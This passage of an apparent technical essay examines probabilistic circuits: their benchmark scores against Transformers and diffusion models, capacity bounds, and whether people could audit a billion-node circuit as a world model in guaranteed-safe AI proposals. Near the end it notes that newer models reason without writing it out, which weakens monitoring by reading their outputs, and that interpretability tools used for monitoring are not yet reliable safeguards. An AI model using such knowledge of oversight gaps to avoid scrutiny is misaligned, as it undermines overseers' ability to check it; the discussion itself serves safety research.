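Zhao and colleagues compared structured circuits with Transformers on two artificial data sets, which follow the earlier adjacent pattern (each token appears twice in a row) and distant pattern (the second half repeats the first) but use random tokens instead of bits. They trained two circuits with the same balanced tree. One keeps the tokens in their original order, and the other places each token in the first half beside its copy in the second. The scores are average negative log-likelihoods per token, in nats, so lower is better.

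| Data | Circuit with original order | Circuit that pairs distant copies | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent | 3.158 | 6.283 | 3.018 |
| Distant | 6.297 | 3.144 | 3.018 |

The Transformer's score is exactly what a perfect model would get on sequences of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 512. Of the 31 tokens to predict, 15 are random, with a loss of ln 512 = 6.24 each, and the other 16 are copies, with a loss of zero. The circuits with the wrong order did no better than guessing every token at random.

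More training could not have helped them, because of the mutual-information bound. With 512 possible tokens, each copied token carries 9 bits. The wrong order separates all 16 tokens from their copies at the first split of the tree, so 144 bits must cross that split. A circuit with 1,000 nodes there can carry at most 10 bits. It loses at least 134 bits on each sequence, or 3.0 per token in the units of the table, so its score cannot fall below about 6.0.

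Zhao and colleagues also state that every structured circuit has some split across which its rank is comparable to a Transformer's. Their proof gives only an upper limit on the circuit's rank, and a particular circuit's rank may be far below it. For example, a circuit with a single product node has rank 1 across every split.

One experiment tested whether a fixed tree also harms other models by restricting the attention of some Transformers to fixed trees, so that each position could use only certain earlier positions. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, the loss rose from 3.818 to 3.827 with one tree and to 3.871 with the other. These increases are small, so a fixed tree may explain little of the gap between circuits and Transformers on short passages of real text.

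The models also differ in how they turn their internal state into a prediction. A hidden Markov model predicts the next token by averaging one fixed distribution per state. Each of these distributions can give at most one token a probability above one half. A model with 128 states can therefore give a probability above one half to at most 128 different tokens, out of the 50,257 in the vocabulary that Zhao and colleagues used. Transformers compute a score for each token and apply a *softmax*, which exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add up to 1. This lets a transformer with even a small state give almost all the probability to any of a very large number of tokens.

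When Zhao and colleagues added a softmax output to hidden Markov models, the models performed about as well as small Transformers on the Penn Treebank. On a larger sample of Wikipedia text, the softmax also helped, but the models still did worse than the Transformers. Replacing a Transformer's softmax with an average of fixed distributions made it perform worse. The plain hidden Markov models had about half as many parameters as the others, which may partly explain why they did worse. With the softmax, a hidden Markov model is no longer a circuit that can compute any marginal in one pass.

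### Decomposable circuits that training does not find

In principle, a decomposable circuit could avoid the limits of a single tree. Zhao and colleagues trained several structured circuits with different trees, joined them with a sum node and continued training. For comparison, they trained the same kind of mixture from the start.

| Data | Best circuit with one tree | Mixture of trained circuits | Mixture trained from the start |
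|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent and distant sequences, mixed | 6.219 | 5.431 | 6.117 |
| Airline enquiries (UD-ATIS) | 6.975 | 6.779 | 6.755 |
| Penn Treebank | 6.527 | 6.527 | 6.531 |

A much better circuit exists for the artificial data. An equal mixture of the two well-matched circuits from the earlier test would need at most one bit per sequence more than the matching circuit alone, and would score about 3.2. Even a single circuit from that test would average about 4.7 on the mixed data, well below the 6.219 in the table. So the circuits in this test were either smaller or less well trained, and their scores do not show what decomposable circuits can represent.

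The Penn Treebank result is also weak evidence about what circuits can represent. The mixture had nine trees, but each circuit had only eight nodes per branch of its tree, so it could carry at most 3 bits across a split. A loss of 6.527 corresponds to guessing among 683 equally likely words in a vocabulary of 10,000. The experiment does show that adding trees did not help at this size. Zhao and colleagues conclude that how to find good decomposable circuits by training is an unsolved problem.

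### The largest trained circuits

*Scaling Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (Liu, Ahmed and Van den Broeck, 2024) introduced PyJuice, software that trains circuits with up to 2.06 million nodes and 2.03 billion edges on one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Nearly all the edges are weighted inputs to sum nodes. Even if all 2.06 million nodes sat at one split, they could carry only 21 bits of information across it.

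They trained two types of circuit on patches of photographs, each with 768 colour values. One type divides the image into rectangles in many different ways. The other, called a *hidden Chow–Liu tree*, follows a tree built from the strongest dependencies in the data. The table gives the average number of bits needed to encode one colour value, which would be 8 without a model.

| Circuit | Edges | ImageNet, shrunk to 32 × 32 | ImageNet | CelebA-HQ (faces) |
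|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles, medium | 107 million | 5.22 | 4.98 | 4.35 |
| Rectangles, large | 405 million | 5.20 | 4.95 | 4.29 |
| Hidden Chow–Liu tree, medium | 40 million | 4.36 | 3.57 | 2.43 |
| Hidden Chow–Liu tree, large | 174 million | 4.33 | 3.53 | 2.38 |

Making a circuit about four times larger saved between 0.02 and 0.06 bits per value. Switching from the large rectangle circuit to the medium tree circuit, which has a tenth as many edges, saved between 0.84 and 1.86 bits. An earlier paper had reported 4.82 bits for a hidden Chow–Liu tree on the shrunken images. Liu and colleagues got 4.33, which they credit to longer training and a wider search for good settings. They also warn that their colour encoding means the results can't be compared with those on ordinary red, green and blue values, so the encoding may explain part of the gain.

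Longer training also helped language models more than extra states did. A hidden Markov model with 4,096 states, trained on sequences of 32 words, had a *perplexity* of 9.78, meaning that predicting the next word was as hard as choosing among 9.78 equally likely words. Many more rounds of training reduced this to 8.81, saving about 4.8 bits per sequence. Doubling the number of states then reduced it to 8.65, saving another 0.85 bits. The small gain is not surprising, since doubling adds only one bit of capacity at each split.

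Larger models need sparser connections. *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices* (2025) replaces each dense weight matrix with a product of sparse matrices and reaches sizes such as 2¹⁹ (524,288) hidden states. A dense matrix of that size would have 2.7 × 10¹¹ weights, while two sparse factors with blocks of 512 and 1,024 together have about 8 × 10⁸. For the same amount of arithmetic, the sparse circuits achieved better likelihoods than dense ones. But 524,288 states carry at most 19 bits across a split, only seven more than 4,096 states.

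Better likelihood does not guarantee realistic output. Ponsford (2026) shows in *Tabular Data Generation with Probabilistic Circuits* that images sampled from circuits trained on ImageNet look poor, and remarks that it is unclear what improving the likelihood achieves in that setting.

### Tables with few columns

Circuits do much better on ordinary tables of data. In *A Sobering Look at Tabular Data Generation via Probabilistic Circuits*, Scassola, Ponsford and colleagues (2026) trained circuits on seven public tables and compared them with *diffusion models*, neural networks that generate data by removing noise step by step. They trained a classifier to tell generated rows from real ones. A score of 1 means the classifier did no better than chance, and 0 means it always told them apart. The table below compares the circuits with TabDiff, a leading diffusion model.

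| Table | Columns | Circuit's units per layer | Circuit's score | TabDiff's score | Training time, circuit | Training time, TabDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15 | 4,096 | 0.855 | 0.841 | 273 s | 11,605 s |
| Beijing | 12 | 4,096 | 0.570 | 0.772 | 582 s | 14,418 s |
| Default | 25 | 512 | 0.262 | 0.591 | 78 s | 13,899 s |
| Diabetes | 36 | 2,048 | 0.792 | 0.562 | 248 s | 32,069 s |
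| Magic | 11 | 2,048 | 0.860 | 0.773 | 39 s | 11,643 s |
| News | 48 | 1,024 | 0.129 | 0.030 | 404 s | 16,040 s |
| Shoppers | 18 | 2,048 | 0.894 | 0.736 | 51 s | 10,321 s |

The circuits scored higher on five of the seven tables, although the difference on Adult is within the variation between training runs. No model did well on News, which has 46 numerical columns, many with skewed distributions. The scores depend heavily on the choice of classifier. With logistic regression, the usual choice, a model that treats all columns as independent gets a perfect score on Adult. With the stronger classifier used for this table, it scores 0.016.

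The circuits had up to ten times as many parameters as the neural networks. Scassola and colleagues explain that circuits need the extra size because they are non-linear only at their inputs. On the Adult dataset, preparing the data by giving very common values their own category and rescaling each numerical column to a bell curve raised the circuit's score from 0.008 to 0.89. The circuits trained on unprepared data also had thousands of units per layer, so the low score was a failure of learning.

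Depth mattered on some tables and not on others. A single sum over 20,000 products scored 0.773 on Adult, not far below the deep circuit, but only 0.133 on Diabetes, where the deep circuit scored 0.792. On Beijing, a sum over 50,000 products scored 0.733, better than the deep circuit.

It is hard to show from a table alone that the underlying distribution needs a larger circuit. Adult has 32,561 training rows, and a mixture with one product for each row reproduces them exactly. By the bound above, the mutual information between any two groups of columns in these rows is therefore at most log₂ 32,561, or about 15 bits. Stronger dependencies may exist in the population, but detecting them takes more rows or assumptions about the people who are not in the table. The 1,282-bit estimate for books likewise depends on language models trained on vast amounts of other text.

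## Could a person read a circuit large enough to model a rich world?

Some AI safety researchers want powerful AI systems to come with a model of the world that people can inspect. A sum-product network looks suited to this because it contains only inputs, products and weighted sums, and a person can check any step by hand. One person could check the 13-node bus network in a few minutes but would need decades to check a network with a billion nodes. In experiments, people have had trouble even with models no bigger than the bus network.

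### World models that people can audit

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an AI system three components. A *world model* predicts the effects of the system's actions, and a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not. The proof is only as good as the world model, so the paper recommends a model that people can understand and audit. On its scale of world models, a trained black-box simulator is at Level 1. Level 3 consists of probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited, though machine learning may have helped to produce them.

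Their examples are mostly probabilistic programs, but a sum-product network could do part of the verification because it can compute the exact probability of a harmful outcome. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) called for world models that are "not only predictive but also formally analyzable". *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* suggests that people might be able to interpret a whole world model at once if all of it had one consistent format.

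A world model simple enough for people to read may be less accurate, which weakens the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering *n* steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this bound is about 90% if ε is 0.0001 but 37% if ε is 0.001.

They also doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate. Instead, the model could list what each person might do, without probabilities, and the verifier would check every possibility. Such a list can be much shorter than a probability model. For the distribution that gives spanning trees slightly more weight, the list is "anything can happen", although every sum-product network for it is exponentially large. But with that list, the verifier can approve only a system that is safe in every case.

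Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that probabilistic models would stay readable as they grew, as he wrote in a comment on John Wentworth's 2022 post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. Today's probabilistic models typically have a handful of parameters that people can interpret. Byrnes argues that a model with the general abilities of a human would have billions of unlabelled nodes and connections, which a program would infer from data. If one method needs five parameters and another needs 5,000, the smaller model is clearly easier to read, but if they need a trillion and a quadrillion, people can read neither.

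### One node a second

At one node a second, without a break, a person needs 11.6 days to read a million nodes and 32 years to read a billion. In eight-hour working days, reading a million nodes takes seven weeks. The largest circuit in the previous section has 2.06 million nodes, which would take 24 days to read without a break. But most of what it learned is in the weights on its 2.03 billion edges, which would take 64 years.

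A thousand people could share a billion nodes and finish reading them in 12 days, but some properties of a circuit depend on all of its parts together. In the earlier network for strings with an even number of 1s, a 0 keeps the count on the same kind of node, "even so far" or "odd so far", and a 1 moves it to the other kind. Suppose the nodes have no labels and the wiring is swapped at some positions, so that a 0 moves the count and a 1 keeps it. Each swap reverses which strings are possible, so someone who has read every position except one still cannot tell whether the string of all 0s is possible.

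The readers could settle this if each reported whether their part contained an odd or even number of swaps, but they would first have to know to count swaps.

The model may also change while people are reading it. *new version of intro to brain like agi safety*, a summary of Byrnes's revised series on brain-like AI, lists scale, continual learning and competitive pressure as unsolved obstacles to relying on interpretability alone. If learning alters a tenth of a million-node model every day, that is 100,000 nodes, more than the 86,400 a person could read in a day at one node a second without stopping.

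### Experiments with small models

One node a second is close to the speed people reach with simple rules. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people online and analysed the responses of the 367 who passed practice questions. Participants read rules about which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They predicted a recommendation, checked one, or judged whether changing one fact would affect it.

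The rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines. Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, although the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Some rules relied on new concepts, such as a named combination of weather and mood, and each new concept added about six seconds. If every node in a circuit were a new concept, a million nodes would add about 69 days.

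People answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept each time it occurred than when they defined it once and then used its name. Longer rules and extra concepts did not significantly affect accuracy, possibly because Lage and colleagues had asked people to put accuracy before speed.

The format that helps people most depends on the problem. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights*, asked 340 people to predict the output of small neural networks with six input attributes, over 27,600 trials. Participants saw a list of weights, a decision tree, or both. Weights helped most with wine quality, where each attribute had a roughly steady effect, and decision trees helped most with classifying mushrooms. People found the trees harder to recall than to read, and they did worse when they had to change an attribute to get a different output.

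Preferences also vary by profession. *How Simple Can It Get* (2026) tested four short forms of a financial rule. People answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly with every form, but finance and risk staff chose the "directional rule" in 57% of assessments, while AI researchers chose point-based forms in 72%.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found that understanding a model's rules did not help people notice its mistakes. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear formula. The formula used either two features or eight, and people saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. Every group saw the same predictions.

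In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-feature formula did best at guessing what it would predict. People who saw all eight coefficients did worst, even behind those who saw none. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to this wrong price than those who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole United States, gave the same result.

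This is probably because the numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a note pointing out unusual combinations of features, and for them the difference nearly disappeared. In the third experiment, people made their own estimates before seeing the formula, and those who saw the coefficients corrected its mistakes better than in the first two.

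The participants were members of the public who spent a few minutes on each task. Experts who audit a model for months would probably do better, but the models they audit would also be much larger. None of these experiments tested a sum-product network.

### The forms that are easiest to follow

The restrictions that make a circuit easier for a person to follow can also make it much larger. In a flat mixture, every product is a complete case that a person can read on its own. In a tree, a reader needs to understand each node in only one place. In a deterministic circuit, each assignment has a single certificate, which explains its probability. If every product follows the same variable tree, that tree describes how the whole circuit is organised.

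The table uses examples from earlier sections and assumes a reading speed of one node a second. The sizes in the last column are lower bounds, and those for trees assume that the hidden constants are 1.

| Restriction | Example | Without the restriction | With the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of products | Two matching halves, 100 bits | 351 nodes, 6 minutes | 10¹⁵ products, 36 million years |
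| Tree | Martens and Medabalimi's function, 1,000 variables | 10,000 nodes, 3 hours | 10³⁰ nodes, 10²² years |
| Deterministic | Row test or column test, 1,000 × 1,000 matrix | 38 million nodes, 14 months | 3 billion nodes, 95 years |
| One variable tree | Three ways of pairing 10,000 bits | 105,000 nodes, 29 hours | 10⁵⁹ nodes, 10⁵² years |

If real distributions resembled these hard examples, people would have to choose between a circuit whose form they can follow and one small enough to read. But restrictions sometimes do little harm on real data. On the Beijing table in the previous section, a flat mixture of 50,000 products did better than a deep circuit. The mixture would still take a week to read, because 50,000 products over 12 columns have 600,000 inputs.

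Unrestricted circuits stay small by reusing parts, but Lage and colleagues' results show that each new part takes the reader extra time. Their named concepts occurred only twice, so naming them saved little text, but the benefit grows with reuse. The earlier expression (*a*₁ + *b*₁)(*a*₂ + *b*₂)…(*a*₂₀ + *b*₂₀) has 20 parts, which would take two minutes to read at six seconds each. Multiplied out, it has about a million terms, which would take 12 days at one second each. These estimates extrapolate well beyond the five concepts and ten lines in the experiment, but no plausible change in the reading times would make the multiplied-out form faster to read.

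### Size and difficulty

A large circuit can be easy to describe. The network for strings with an even number of 1s has millions of nodes if the strings are long enough, but if every position is wired the same way, a person can understand it by checking one position and using a program to confirm that the rest match. The two circuits in the "deterministic" row of the table are also easy to describe, since a few sentences explain the row test and the column test. The spanning-tree distribution can be described in one short sentence.

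A small circuit can be hard to understand. In a hidden Markov model with 64 states, one step has only 64 sum nodes, but each has 64 weights, for a total of 4,096. The states have no names that would explain what any of these weights means.

Wentworth argues that probabilistic models look readable because their variables have names. In his example diagram, the season affects rain and the use of a sprinkler, and either can make a pavement wet and therefore slippery. If we replace "season", "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings, the calculations stay the same, but the diagram explains nothing. He concludes that working out what an unlabelled node stands for is the same problem in a probabilistic model as in a neural network. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) had already questioned the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not.

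In a sum-product network, the inputs do keep their names, because each refers to a variable in the data. The inner nodes are the difficulty, and even a perfect fit to the data does not fix their meaning. Earlier we read the bus network's hidden choices as a wet or dry season and a blocked or clear drain. A network with nine nodes gives exactly the same distribution with only one hidden choice:

| Hidden choice | Weight | Rain | Wet road | Late bus |
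|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The chances of rain are exactly 2/3 and 18/55. The probability of rain, a wet road and a late bus is then 0.144 + 0.0072 = 0.1512, as before. No amount of data about rain, roads and buses can show which network has the right hidden causes, but the difference matters when predicting the effect of an action. If we take the larger network's hidden causes literally, clearing the drain leaves the chance of rain at 0.48. If we read the smaller network the same way and switch its only hidden cause to B, the chance of rain falls to 0.33, which makes no sense if that cause is a drain.

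We also learn little from the lower bounds about how circuits compare with neural networks, because the bounds compare one class of circuits with another, or circuits with functions that are easy to compute in some other way. If a distribution needs 10³⁰ nodes as a sum-product network, no one could read that network, but this doesn't make a neural network for the same distribution any easier to read. Byrnes thinks it plausible that probabilistic programs need far fewer parameters than neural networks for the same task. Circuits may not have this advantage, since the ones trained on ordinary tables in the previous section had up to ten times as many parameters as the neural networks.

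### Asking questions instead of reading

People use large computer programs and encyclopedias without reading all of them. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) distinguishes *simulatable* models, which a person can inspect all at once and use to calculate the output, from models that people can understand part by part. A circuit with a million nodes is too large to be simulatable, but people might still be able to understand its parts.

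Sum-product networks have an advantage here because every node is a probability distribution over its scope, provided the inputs are probability distributions and the weights at each sum add up to 1. In the bus network, M₁ gives a wet road probability 0.65 and a late bus probability 0.5, while M₂ gives them 0.35 and 0.3. A program can calculate such probabilities for any node, or draw typical examples from it, to help a person decide whether the node deserves a name. This is less helpful near the root, where a node may cover thousands of variables.

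A person can also query the whole circuit without looking inside it. At a billion steps a second, a computer needs about two seconds to compute a marginal probability from a circuit with two billion edges. An auditor could compute the exact probability, under the model, that a patient gets two drugs that are dangerous together. The circuit could also be used to flag unusual cases, such as a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, by calculating how improbable they are. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' fourth experiment, a note flagging an unusual case helped people catch the formula's mistake more than seeing its coefficients did.

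However, the auditor has to think of the right questions, because there are far too many to ask them all and a serious error might affect only a few answers. Any event the auditor asks about must also be easy to express in the model's variables, and "someone comes to harm" often is not.

For some models, people can read a short source instead of the circuit compiled from it. The monitoring rule for computer networks, for example, takes one sentence, although its decomposable circuits can be exponentially large. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as probabilistic programs, which may be readable because the language models learned from code that people wrote. The size bounds do not limit the length of such a program, but they do apply to the circuit if the verifier compiles the program into one to compute exact probabilities.

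A circuit that a program has learned directly from data has no short source to read, unless someone finds one afterwards.

### The same problem in neural networks

People who study neural networks have faced the problem of scale for years. Jack Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully, by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. This has proved difficult, and over the past year the team has moved towards safety work that should be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

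One reason for the change is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can't rely as much on reading what the models write. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. Anthropic uses such tools in its monitoring, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team also moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

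Others are more hopeful about reading the parts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative responses are counted separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the exact percentages depend on what counts as one job. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. A companion paper to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also reports that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely.

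Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million of these neurons, so a person who read one short description a second would need 19 days. Two percent of the neurons is more than 30,000. The descriptions would still leave out how the neurons work together, which was the other half of the Anthropic team's original aim. A sum-product network with 1.6 million nodes would take just as long to read, but a program could calculate exactly what each node contributes to any marginal probability, whereas a description of a neuron is a hypothesis that someone has to test.
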